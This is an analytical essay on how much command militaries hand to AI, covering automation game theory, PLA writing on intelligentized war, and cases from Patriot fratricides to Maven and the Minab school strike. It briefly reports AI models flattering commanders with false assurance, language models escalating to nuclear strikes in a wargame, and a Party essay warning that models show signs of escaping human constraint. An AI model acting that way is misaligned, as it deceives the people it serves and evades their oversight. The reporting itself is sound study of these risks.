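Armies may give machines more control than the delay limit requires if they fear what the other side will do. In a question Scharre still quotes, Robert Work asked how the United States should respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" and the machines' decisions "are bad, but they're faster."

A simple game shows the pressure to automate. Two rivals each decide whether to keep people in command or hand command to machines. Higher numbers are better, and the first number in each box is ours.

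| | Rival keeps people | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| **We keep people** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **We automate** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the rival keeps people in command, we get 4 by automating and 3 by holding back. If the rival automates, we get 2 by automating and 1 by holding back. Automating is better for us whatever the rival does, and the rival reasons the same way. So both automate and get 2, although both would have preferred the 3 they started with. This can happen even if neither government wants it or thinks badly of human judgment.

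The risk of accidents can make keeping people in command the better choice. If automating carries a 5 percent chance of a disaster that takes 30 points from the side responsible, the expected loss is 1.5 points. Automating then yields 2.5 points instead of 4 against a rival that keeps people in command, and 0.5 instead of 2 against one that automates, so keeping people is better in both cases. Any expected loss above 1 has this effect. With a smaller loss, both sides still automate but end up worse off. At 0.5, each gets 1.5 points, half of what it would get if both kept people in command.

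This works only if the side that automates bears the harm from its own accidents. It does when a missile battery shoots down friendly aircraft, as American Patriot batteries did in 2003. It bears less of the harm when a malfunction kills people in a neutral country or starts a fight that neither side wanted. If half the expected harm from each side's accidents falls on the other, restraint is the better choice only when the total from one side's accidents exceeds 2 points. At 1.8, each government still gains 0.1 points by automating, and once both have done so, each is left with 0.2.

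The decision to automate also depends on how much harm governments expect from it. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre denied that an AI arms race was under way but warned that belief in one could lead militaries to cut corners on testing. Less testing makes accidents more likely and leaves commanders less able to estimate how likely they are. A government could automate because it put the harm at 0.5 when the true figure was 1.5.

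The same table can be used to consider Work's question about bad decisions. The 4 in the corner is based on the assumption that an automated force beats a human one. If the automated force's decisions are so poor that the lone automator gets only 2.5, we do better to keep people as long as the rival does, but to automate if the rival has. Each side then wants to copy the other, and the outcome depends on whether they can trust and check each other. If the fast side's mistakes were also bad enough that a slower opponent got more than 2 against it, keeping people would be best in every case. Peter Roberts of RUSI, a British defense think tank, said in RUSI's *Autonomous weapons* that AI systems will make bad decisions too, "just faster." So the answer to Work depends on how much speed is worth in battle compared with being right, and the numbers in the table are only assumptions about that.

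American officials have disagreed about this for a decade. In August 2016 Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, warned that the United States might put itself at a disadvantage by insisting on human control (Breaking Defense, 2016). He worried that Work was too optimistic in believing that people teamed with machines would beat robots without oversight. Later, as secretary of the Air Force, Kendall went further, saying, "If the human is in the loop, you will lose" (quoted by Hill and Gerras). He allowed that people could supervise the AI, as long as they did not try to intervene. In 2017 Work said surprise would be endemic in wars fought with smarter machines, because nobody can judge from outside what software-run weapons can do and many of a rival's advances would stay hidden until the fighting began (Breaking Defense, 2017).

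A military can make this choice separately for each task. For a ship's missile defenses, the benefit of automating is the ship's survival, and the usual accident is a wasted interceptor. Delaying a decision to strike an enemy's capital by a few minutes may do no harm, while a mistaken strike could widen the war. A government could sensibly automate its missile defenses but not the decision to strike a capital, even if its rival automated both.

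### Is an order written in advance a form of control?

Lacey argues that the commander's intent would keep people in control. They would still choose the war's purpose, its limits and the risks worth taking, and the machines would follow those choices more faithfully than tired officers do. Armies already work partly this way. Under mission command, senior leaders set the aims and local units choose the means, because a general cannot direct every platoon. A captain who switches a ship's defenses to automatic gives the same kind of order, and has time to think about it before the missiles arrive. In this sense, people still make the decision under the delay limit, but they make it earlier.

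How much control a commander keeps depends on whether they understand the order. Lacey's expected range includes a commander's intent of 30,000 pages. At two minutes a page, one person would need 1,000 hours, or 25 working weeks, to read it, and the text would keep changing as weapons and enemies changed. Teams of people and AI systems would draft it, and human staff would choose among the most promising options. A commander who signed it would be approving thousands of decisions at once, a shortcut that Hill and Gerras say turns control into an illusion. In peacetime, though, a staff would have months to divide up the reading and argue about it, which nobody has in battle.

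Two exercises at the Army War College suggest how such drafting could go wrong. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a July 2025 war game in which one team asked an AI system running OpenAI's GPT-4o for a plan early on. The plan ignored limits on resources. The team realized this half an hour into play, but one member still defended the plan: "The machine said it was okay." In the other exercise, students planned a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. Neither the students nor the AI raised Taiwan. The students' final proposal was far less aggressive than the AI's first recommendation.

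The exercises do not establish Wilcox and Metcalf's conclusions that generative AI cannot reason about situations without precedent and that no one can automate mission command. They call the evidence anecdotal, it comes from an old model, and the students missed Taiwan too. The anchoring effect is more worrying for Lacey's plan, because it is a human tendency that a better model could make worse. A staff that has seen the AI's drafts prove right fifty times will be slower to question the next one.

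Wilcox and Metcalf also ask what happens when a unit's initiative replaces the goals its commander set, or can succeed only with reserves meant for someone else. A human subordinate can ask the commander, and has often served with them long enough to guess the answer. Lacey's agents would refer the matter to a more senior agent working from the same document. That would be good enough if war were, as he says, "always and everywhere a matter of mathematical attrition." But the Marine Corps, whose war college employs him, teaches that a military decision is "not merely a mathematical computation," according to doctrine quoted in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*.

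Some orders are hard to write down. In Stanford News' *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity*, Scharre, a former Army Ranger, described a little girl he did not shoot. He believes a robot programmed to obey the laws of war would have shot her, and he asked how anyone would write the rules for such a case ahead of time. Soldiers can also act on vague instructions, and his example to 80,000 Hours was "You're allowed to use force to defend yourself, but don't start a war." His interviewer replied that modern language models can handle vague guidance too, and seem able to weigh the stakes. Scharre allowed that they might. If she is right, the intent need not cover every case, because the AI would fill the gaps sensibly. But people would then be relying on the AI's judgment, and testing that judgment in situations nobody had planned for would matter more than the thousands of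 pages.

Many of those situations will be political. Three hours into the war, the enemy's government might fall and its successor might offer a ceasefire, or an ally might close its airspace. An intent could include instructions for both, but no staff will think of everything, and in Lacey's design people give no orders after the first.

The delay limit does not require removing people from command. Scharre compares the human role in such a war to that of a coach on the sidelines, who cannot play the ball but can change the instructions. Lacey objects to intervention because the machine has to wait for a person. But while a cabinet debates a ceasefire, the swarms can keep fighting at full speed under the old intent until a new one arrives. Husain's version of hyperwar allows for this. He told C4ISRNET that commanders can "continue to supply intent" while machines do most of the fighting.

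But the new intent has to reach the weapons, and both sides would be jamming each other's communications. Lacey sends command agents along with the swarms for this reason, so a swarm that lost contact would keep following the last version it had received. A commander can limit the damage by giving every order an expiry time, after which the weapons stop attacking unless someone renews the order. Small drones have a built-in limit because their batteries run out in minutes or hours, but underwater drones that can wait for weeks and agents hidden in an enemy's computer network have no such limit.

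## What do Chinese military strategists say?

Hill and Gerras expect China to hand lethal decisions to machines, and if the US government believed them, it would have a strong reason to do the same. Some Chinese military writers also expect this. Most published Chinese military writers want people to stay in command, but by this many of them mean directing the war as a whole without approving each attack.

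### Where the "singularity" came from

In March 2016, the month Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol, Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College published "Artificial Intelligence: Disruptively Changing the Rules of the Game" on an official Chinese military website. In a passage quoted in *The Singularity Warfare* (Bariiev, 2025), Chen predicted that combat would speed up until it reached a "singularity," where the human brain could no longer cope and people would have to give up most decisions to machines. Chen still expected people to be on the loop, mostly watching and occasionally intervening, though at that speed their control might be only nominal.

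In her 2017 report, Kania attributed the idea to "certain PLA thinkers" in the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces, but her only source for the word was Chen's article. She also warned that the PLA probably had no consensus on taking people out of the loop and was unlikely to move to full autonomy soon. Later writers have been less careful. Bariiev, for example, attributes Chen's forecast to China's defense ministry, though Chen was one writer at an army college.

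Others besides Chen were impressed by computers that could play Go. Kania describes a workshop on the match that drew leading strategists from the PLA's main academies, and a newspaper commentary that compared the board to a battlefield and the player to a commander. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a Go player can see every piece and knows the rules, while a commander has to guess where the enemy is and what the enemy's government will accept.

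### An official goal without an agreed doctrine

The PLA officially calls the coming kind of war "intelligentized." Chinese writers divide modern warfare into stages, according to Pollpeter and Kerrigan's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021), a study for the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organization. In mechanized warfare, armies competed to build tanks, ships and aircraft with more range, mobility and firepower. In the 1990s the emphasis moved to "informatized" warfare, in which networks connect those weapons and each side tries to gather information and deny it to the enemy. Intelligentized warfare adds AI that does some of the thinking people used to do with that information.

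Xi Jinping, who leads both the Communist Party and the military, made "military intelligentization" an official goal in October 2017, when he told the Party congress that the PLA should speed it up. He used the word three times at the next congress, in 2022. At a Politburo study session in July 2026, he called for wider use of AI and autonomous control in defense, according to InternetUA's account of a Bloomberg report (2026).

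The goal commits the PLA to acquiring AI but does not settle which decisions AI will make in battle. Pollpeter and Kerrigan concluded in 2021 that the PLA had no official understanding of intelligentized warfare and would need one before it could write a doctrine. Officers were still proposing different arrangements in August 2026, according to InternetUA's description of two articles in *China Military Science*, a leading military journal. In one, a major general who heads a PLA engineering university wanted AI to automate decisions in real time. In the other, researchers from his university and the National University of Defense Technology recommended strengthening decisions that people and machines make together.

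### Who would command

Pollpeter and Kerrigan searched six Chinese outlets for the terms "intelligent warfare" and "military intelligentization" and sorted the resulting 52 articles by theme. The articles were published between 18 October 2017, the day of Xi's speech, and 1 December 2020. About 69 percent came from *PLA Daily*, the military's official newspaper, and more than a quarter had authors from the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's top research institute.

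Most of these writers expected people to decide when to start fighting, how to fight and when to stop. Some cited Marxist and Maoist teaching that people are the decisive factor in war. Others argued that the PLA had beaten stronger enemies with flexible tactics no machine could have invented. One wrote that giving machines complete autonomy would be "a disaster for the whole human race."

A minority of strategists thought machines would take over as war became too fast and complicated for people. One cited AlphaGo to argue that neural networks capable of "self-evolution" would take people out of the loop. The same writer expected the roles to reverse, with people supporting the machines' decisions.

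Many supporters of human command would let machines do the fighting, so the two camps are closer than they seem. In one article, people choose the targets, assign the missions and define success, and the weapons then scout, attack and assess the damage by themselves. This closely resembles Lacey's commander's intent. Iida (2020), a researcher at Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, also found that PLA writers expect people to move from the front to the rear, where they would set strategy and command campaigns. The majority's view would therefore do little to reassure an American officer who worries about tempo.

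Some civilian scholars expect much less to change. Jia and Wang (2020), who taught at China Foreign Affairs University and Peking University, described current AI as a tool that processes data according to explicit rules. They thought it would speed up the OODA loop and make forces more flexible and harder to destroy, but leave nuclear deterrence intact and help preserve the balance between the great powers.

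In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (US National Defense University Press, 2025), Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, reviewed all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that *PLA Daily* published in 2023, after Xi's second congress speech. Of these, 132 discussed intelligentization, including 40 on military decisions and 27 on uncrewed weapons.

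Some Chinese military strategists expected AI to take over command in three phases. It would first help commanders, for example by finding similar battles in history, then write whole operational plans from a commander's guidance, and finally dominate decisions from planning through combat. A few predicted that AI would upgrade itself at high speed during a war and fight in ways that existing theory could not explain. Others warned that weapons could escape control, that an enemy could feed false data to the software, and that operations could move faster than political leaders and turn a crisis into a war.

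Takagi concluded that the PLA knows the dangers but may still be overestimating AI, because it hopes a new form of war will make its old problems irrelevant. One author compared those problems to the horse manure that filled London's streets until cars replaced horses. Takagi compared the PLA's thinking to that of 1920s theorists who thought bombing alone could win wars. But the warnings and the enthusiasm often came from different authors, so their articles show that both views circulate in the PLA, not that its leaders have weighed one against the other.

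### How much the newspapers can reveal

*PLA Daily* publishes only authorized articles, so they are better evidence of what the military is willing to say repeatedly than of what officers believe. Lim (2026) reads them this way in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*. Lim searched the full text of more than 145,000 articles from January 2018 to June 2026, using combinations of keywords and nearby phrases. The number of articles stating that a human commander has final authority over AI-enabled operations rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025.

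That is a 3.4-fold increase, but the number of articles about AI also rose over the same period, from 967 to 2,513. Assertions of human authority therefore became only slightly more frequent, rising from about 4.7 to 6.1 for every hundred articles on AI.

Meanwhile, Xi has been removing the commanders the newspaper trusts so much. In January 2026 the defense ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. Five of the six members Xi appointed to the commission in 2022 have now gone. Lim argues that the purges and the enthusiasm for AI both come from Xi's desire to control an army whose competence he doubts. If Lim is right, China has a reason to automate that is unrelated to American speed, and American restraint would not remove it.

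The same distrust could have the opposite effect. Kania noted that PLA leaders like to keep authority at the top, and that commanders sometimes bypass several levels of command to direct small units. Such leaders might prefer software to subordinates, or might refuse to delegate to either. Software can also be politically unreliable. In 2017 the Chinese company Tencent took down two chatbots after they criticized the Party, one of which had called it corrupt and incompetent.

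A newspaper search probably can't settle which motive is stronger. None of the 52 articles Pollpeter and Kerrigan examined proposed AI as a remedy for weak officers, although outsiders have long suspected that motive. Perhaps few officers see AI that way, or perhaps nobody could print it. It is also hard to tell from the articles which systems work. In *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, Meia Nouwens of the International Institute for Strategic Studies suggests that if Chinese companies succeed with AI that makes decisions in civilian life, the PLA is probably making progress with similar software for command.

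### Rong and Hu on AGI

Chinese military writing about AI mostly concerns systems for particular tasks. *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, which Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng published in *PLA Daily* on 21 January 2025, is an exception. Both belong to the Joint Operations College of China's National Defense University, which trains the PLA's most senior commanders. Hu, who held the rank of major general, was the chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. The Chinese phrase for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI," a common term in industrial policy, but Rong and Hu use the English letters after the first mention and describe human-level intelligence.

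Rong and Hu compare present-day AI with cyber weapons, which many governments first overrated. If AI only improved existing weapons, it might disappoint in the same way. They expect AGI to be different, partly because of its speed and breadth of knowledge, but "more importantly" because it would accelerate science and technology. This is close to the first two steps of Lacey's argument, though they do not discuss how long it would take to turn a discovery into a weapon.

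On the risk of war, Rong and Hu start from the historian Geoffrey Blainey's theory that wars begin when governments misjudge each other's strength or will, which implies that better intelligence should make war rarer. But they argue that AGI would also create new uncertainties, because people cannot see how it reaches its conclusions, and that accurate predictions could make leaders overconfident. They also think AGI favors attack, which would make striking first the best defense.

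Suppose each side has 1,000 missile launchers and a surprise attack destroys 70 percent of the enemy's. Whoever attacks first then has 1,000 launchers against 300, so each side has a reason to attack merely because it fears the other will. If a surprise attack destroyed only 10 percent, the side that waited would still have 900, and neither would need to hurry. The danger depends on how much AGI helps the attacker. Rong and Hu mention speed and swarms, but AGI might also improve air defenses or help an army hide its launchers.

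They next consider whether AGI could deter war, as nuclear weapons are supposed to. They write that a government would lose much of the deterrent effect if it refused to let AGI fire weapons, but that letting it do so would leave human lives to a machine with no stake in them. They cite a wargame study in which language models suddenly launched nuclear attacks, even from a neutral position. But refusing would weaken deterrence this much only if a human decision to retaliate would come too late. If enough weapons would survive the first attack, leaders could take hours to decide and still deter it.

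Rong and Hu conclude that AGI may change the form of war but not its essence, which is forcing an enemy to submit to one's will. They think human nature, shaped by culture, history and values, is very hard for a machine to reproduce. They insist on human control because someone might misuse AI in a moment of passion. This is an odd reason, because the passion would be human. They leave open whether control is possible, quoting the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's remark that he has never seen a more intelligent thing controlled by a less intelligent one.

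They end by advising the PLA to learn to work with AGI and to guard against an adversary's "AGI surprise strike." They presumably meant the United States, whose AI companies have far more computing power than China's. Little published discussion appears to have followed. According to the article's English translator, PLA writers in 2025 and 2026 turned to practical matters such as procurement and using models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

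### A digital chief of staff

The war that the United States and Israel fought against Iran in 2026 gave those writers a practical example. Liu Zhen's *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military*, in the South China Morning Post, describes an April commentary in *PLA Daily*. Its author called the war a turning point, the first in which a military had used AI throughout an operation, from analyzing intelligence and identifying targets to planning attacks and assessing the results, and urged the PLA to adopt AI faster, above all for tracking an enemy and predicting its intentions. In June *PLA Daily* warned officers about models that bend facts to suit their users' biases, as Liu reported in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (2026). Such a model could quickly give false assurance to a commander who wanted to hear that an attack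 would succeed.

An experiment reported the same April gives some idea of what the PLA wants from such software. Researchers from the PLA and the National University of Defense Technology described a "digital chief of staff" for battalion commanders in the journal *Command Control & Simulation*. It combines a language model with a constantly updated map, according to La República's *China prueba una IA militar que toma decisiones en combate* (2026). Its main task is to identify critical information requirements, the unanswered questions on which a mission depends.

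The researchers tested it in a simulated amphibious landing, the kind of operation an invasion of Taiwan would need. According to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială militară a Chinei i-a depășit pe comandanții umani*, they compared it with five military experts who averaged 12 years' service and had researched amphibious warfare. At one point the software detected an enemy armored battalion on the move and identified that it lacked information on the enemy's reserves, which could have been preparing an ambush. Within seconds it recommended sending scouts to find them.

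The command team's OODA loop became 43 percent faster, and the software recalled important information with more than 90 percent accuracy while the enemy jammed communications. If the 43 percent is a cut in time, a cycle that took an hour would take 34 minutes. That would be a useful advantage, but people can easily work at that pace, which is far slower than the microseconds in Lacey's account. Accurate recall does not guarantee a good plan, and the test was small, with five experts and one scenario. The software works less well for a new commander with no record of past decisions, and the Ukrainian magazine *Focus* reports that the researchers had not tested it in cities or mountains.

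News reports, most of which drew on the South China Morning Post, went further and said that AI had outperformed human commanders. That newspaper had misread the journal before. In January 2024 it reported that PLA researchers had connected a military AI to commercial chatbots, but Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* found that the underlying paper was mostly speculation and described no meaningful experiment. The 2026 reports give much more detail about the test, but they still describe the AI as an adviser, and they differ on whether it only recommended sending the scouts or sent them itself.

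Another PLA project put AI in command, but only in simulation. In 2024 Stephen Chen of the South China Morning Post reported that scientists at the Joint Operations College, where Rong and Hu work, had built a "virtual commander" that imitated a human one, including human flaws. It had supreme authority in large computer wargames, but the scientists kept it in the laboratory because China forbids AI to lead its armed forces. The PLA can use such simulations to learn how a machine would command a war without changing that rule, and outsiders would not see how well the machine performed.

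### The Party journal's warning

In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay by Qing Yuan (2026) that included a warning about losing control of AI. The essay, whose title means "How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance," is mainly about international rules. On war, Qing Yuan wrote that intelligent command systems shorten the time for decisions and that an algorithm's misjudgment could easily escalate a conflict. Qing Yuan then warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraint, and that during an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals that people did not intend and might even threaten human survival.

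Qing Yuan's essay is a more authoritative statement than Rong and Hu's questions, though Qing Yuan gave no examples of models escaping and did not argue that self-improving AI would speed up war. *Qiushi*'s website reprinted the section with these warnings on 27 November. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Chinese officials had already been preparing for some of the same risks, The Straits Times reported in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

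Some readers took the essay as the journal's opinion rather than a change of policy. jacquesthibs also points out that Qing Yuan did not call for slowing AI, and that some Chinese readers understand the phrase for "intelligence explosion" as a looser "burst" of intelligence. Qing Yuan blamed unnamed countries' export controls for destroying the trust needed for cooperation on military AI. Three days after the essay appeared, Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two had agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions, but China's short record of the meeting gave few further details.

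## How much do people still decide in today's wars?

An agreement to keep people involved, like the one Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting, would change little if officers already approve attacks without really deciding on them. Whether they still decide depends on what the machine does, what it leaves to the person and how much time the person has. These factors differ widely between missile defenses, attack drones and the software that helps a headquarters choose targets.

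### The Patriot's minute

The crew of an automatic missile defense like the Phalanx decides only whether to turn the automatic mode on. Scharre said in an 80,000 Hours interview that militaries have had such modes since at least the 1980s but have not used them widely in conflicts. He also mentioned accidents, in which American Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

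On 23 March 2003 a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado, killing both crew members, and on 2 April another destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. A British Ministry of Defence investigation of the first case found that the Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as a missile of the kind that homes in on radars. The aircraft did not answer the electronic signal used to identify friendly planes, and the battery had no data link of its own to show what other units could see. The Patriot crew had about a minute, which was enough time to check something, but nearly all the information they could check came from the system that had made the mistake. They fired in what they believed was self-defense.

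A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot batteries had worked largely automatically and that their crews had learned to trust the software. That made sense for the heavy missile attacks the Patriot was built to stop. In Iraq, however, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Iraqi forces made nine ballistic missile attacks, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each attack. At that ratio, a system that mistakes one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile will raise about as many false alarms as real ones. The board recommended giving operators more control, so a military can choose to take back some of the control it has lost to a machine.

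### Who picks the target in Ukraine

Ukrainian drones have become more autonomous mainly because of jamming. A remotely piloted drone that loses its radio link usually misses. In July 2024 a Ukrainian official told Reuters that most units flying first-person-view drones, small craft steered through an onboard camera, hit their targets 30 to 50 percent of the time, and that the rate for new pilots could be as low as 10 percent (Hunder, *Ukraine rolls out dozens of AI systems*). The official expected AI to raise the rate to about 80 percent. At that rate, a unit that now needs two or three drones to destroy a truck would need little more than one.

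The usual remedy is terminal guidance. A pilot flies the drone toward the enemy and selects a target, and software steers the last part of the flight. Scharre recalled in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence* that the software he saw demonstrated in Ukraine in 2024 did little more than lock onto some pixels and keep them centered. At the end of 2025, pilots still flew most drones by remote control.

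By October 2026 dozens of Ukrainian units were using the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a drone with terminal guidance, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). Its onboard computer takes over for the last 500 meters, which take 18 seconds at 100 kilometers an hour. In a test that NPR watched, the pilot selected a moving car, saw a red flash that meant the drone had locked on, and let go of the control stick. The pilot still chooses the target, but if jamming cuts the link during those 18 seconds, nobody can call the drone off when a civilian steps into view.

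On longer flights, people leave more decisions to AI. A weapons expert at the publisher Janes told the BBC that Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornet drones toward a rough area more than 100 miles away and let AI direct them onto Russian military targets as they find them (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). If that is right, the drone chooses its own target within an area a person has picked, which meets the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. But Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that people still largely choose the targets, as relayed by the Bulgarian site Dnes.bg. He said that a Hornet stays in contact with its operator through a Starlink satellite terminal, and that the target lock helps when a steep dive breaks the connection. Both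 accounts could be true of different missions.

Russia may have gone further. Ukrainian engineers found that some captured Russian drones lacked the communications parts for remote control but had enough computing power to recognize targets, according to Verkkouutiset's *Venäjän drooneissa iso muutos*, a Finnish account of research at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington institute. Without a radio link, no operator could have intervened after launch.

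The case for automation is strongest for interceptors, the drones that hunt other drones, because their targets fly fast and dodge. In June 2026 Ukraine's defense minister announced that an interceptor had destroyed a Russian Shahed attack drone with 95 percent of the process automated, so that the operator only had to click once, according to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026). The practice was still rare. Varenikova's *Ucrania usa la IA para derribar drones de Rusia* reports that SkyFall, a large Ukrainian manufacturer, had counted dozens of AI-assisted hits by its interceptors since the previous November, among thousands of interceptions.

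Many units avoid jamming by flying drones that trail a fiber-optic cable, which gives the enemy no signal to jam and keeps the pilot in control until impact. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reported that these drones now make up 70 percent of those Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. No commitment that large has been reported for autonomous targeting. The cable would not help an army that was short of reaction time, because a pilot reacts no faster over a cable than over a radio.

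Yaroslav Azhnyuk told NPR that Ukraine would lose if Russia used AI to make decisions and Ukraine refused, because machines decide in microseconds while people take minutes, hours or even days. His company's Lupynis still leaves the choice of target to a pilot. Developers hesitate to go further because a drone that flies 200 kilometers alone could develop a fault and threaten friendly troops or civilians, one expert told the Ukrainian agency UNN in *Without GPS and constant communication*. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, thinks drones that need little or no human intervention still fall short of their promise, according to Defense Daily's *Former Ukrainian Adviser Says Drones Still Lack Full Autonomy*.

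### Twenty seconds in Gaza

Among systems that only recommend targets, critics most often cite Israel's Lavender as an example of nominal human control. Lavender marked individuals as suspected militants. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) draws on investigations that the magazines +972 and Local Call published in 2023 and 2024, which quoted unnamed members of the Israeli military. One source said they normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, just long enough to make sure the target was male.

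According to the same investigations, about 10 percent of the markings were errors, and some of the people marked had only a loose connection to an armed group or none. Checking a target's sex would catch very few of these mistakes, since a man wrongly marked as a militant would pass the check. At 20 seconds per name, a reviewer would get through 180 names an hour, about 18 of them wrongly marked.

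The Israeli military disputes this account. It has described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The 20-second figure is one anonymous person's estimate of how long they themselves tended to spend, so it cannot show how long reviews usually took.

Lacey writes in Small Wars Journal that Lavender found targets so efficiently that commanders had only 20 seconds to decide. In the original report, however, the source described how little time they spent, not how little they had. Another source complained of working "like a factory" and said superiors judged the staff by the number of targets they produced.

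According to Tech Brew, a former Israeli chief of staff said that one of the military's AI systems could generate about 100 targets a day, up from about 50 per year previously. Ten officers working eight-hour shifts could spend 48 minutes on each of 100 targets. Lavender's lists of people may have been far longer than 100 names, but commanders could still have allowed more time for each name by adding reviewers or shortening the lists.

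### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

Lacey's other example is the American air campaign against Iran in 2026, in which he says the Maven Smart System made it possible to plan and execute more than 13,000 strikes in 38 days. The number comes from the US military. CENTCOM, the command responsible for the Middle East, gave a total of more than 13,000 in its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), issued on 6 April. Two days later General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, repeated the total and said major combat had lasted 38 days, according to Defense One's *Hegseth declares 'decisive military victory' in Iran* (2026). Both were counting targets struck rather than strikes, and a large target may need several strikes.

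American forces hit an average of about 340 targets a day, but the pace fell as the war went on. They hit more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) reported a total of about 6,000, and CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026) reported more than 11,000. These rounded totals work out to roughly 460 targets a day in the first 13 days, 310 in the next 16 and 220 in the last nine. Software that can process a target in minutes does not slow down during a war, so something else probably set the pace, perhaps the supply of munitions or of targets worth hitting.

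Maven's share of the work is less certain than the total number of targets struck. Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* (2026) reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said the operation had "leveraged" the system to strike 13,000 targets. That does not mean Maven proposed all of them. The Pentagon and Palantir, which builds the system, declined to comment on its performance, according to Al-Monitor.

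CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes computer-vision models that search drone video and satellite images and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. Analysts confirm or reject the label. An officer can then select the target, compare a ranked list of aircraft or missiles that could reach it, and order the strike from the same screen. An unnamed official quoted in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* said that computer vision made targeting ten times faster and that language models made it another five times faster. Lacey reverses the two figures, giving fivefold for computer vision and tenfold for language models, so the combined speed-up is fiftyfold in both accounts.

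Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said people would always decide what to shoot and when, while AI cut work that used to take hours or days to seconds, according to RTÉ. How much time people had to decide depended on the kind of target. Caine said more than 4,000 of the targets were "dynamic," meaning they emerged during the fighting and forces attacked them immediately, LatestLY reported. That is a little over 100 a day. The other 9,000 or so, more than two-thirds of the total, were presumably planned in advance. Reviewers normally check planned targets again 24 to 48 hours before the attack, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026).

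Examining each of 340 targets a day for an hour would take about 43 people working eight-hour shifts, and the United States could easily have found them. So for most of the campaign, neither the number of targets nor the speed of the fighting forced anyone to approve an attack without examining it.

### The school in Minab

The targets planned for the first day included an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound in the southern town of Minab. Part of the compound had become an elementary school. Two Tomahawk missiles hit the school on 28 February, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children.

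Critics immediately blamed AI, but in March former officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that the mistake was human. They said analysts had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school that a simple internet search could have revealed. The military was using AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets, while this site had probably been on a list for years.

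The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) later gave a fuller account, based on officials directly involved in the Pentagon's unpublished investigation. Walls separating the school from the base were visible from space by 2017. One analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Staff entered the site into Maven with its old classification, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Preparing lists of proposed targets had taken hours in past wars, and Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes. Some staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, although Palantir says that finding such gaps is not its job. Officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to CNN's sources, cited in The New Arab's *US ignored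 intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

The two accounts are compatible. People introduced the error, and it would have been in the database even without AI. But each group had reason to think that someone or something else had checked the site, and the software made that easier to believe. Reviewers had far more time than the Patriot crew, so slow human reactions cannot explain the failure.

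### Approval without judgment

Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it, even when other information contradicts it. In a 1999 experiment, *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students perform a simulated flight task that included watching gauges. Some students also had a computer aid that pointed out problems and recommended responses. The aid was usually right, but the researchers sometimes made it fail. When it failed to mention a problem, students with the aid responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those without it. When it recommended the wrong action, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, although accurate gauges showed that it was wrong.

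The participants were students, not targeting officers, and the researchers made the aid fail more often than a good system would. The first result is still the more troubling one for Minab, because the students had stopped looking for problems the aid did not mention, even though it had given them no false information.

Amoroso and colleagues use this tendency to argue that decision-support software can leave people formally in charge but without real authority. Armies want a person to approve each attack partly so that someone can catch the machine's mistakes. To do that, the person needs enough time, enough understanding of how the machine reached its advice, and real freedom to reject it.

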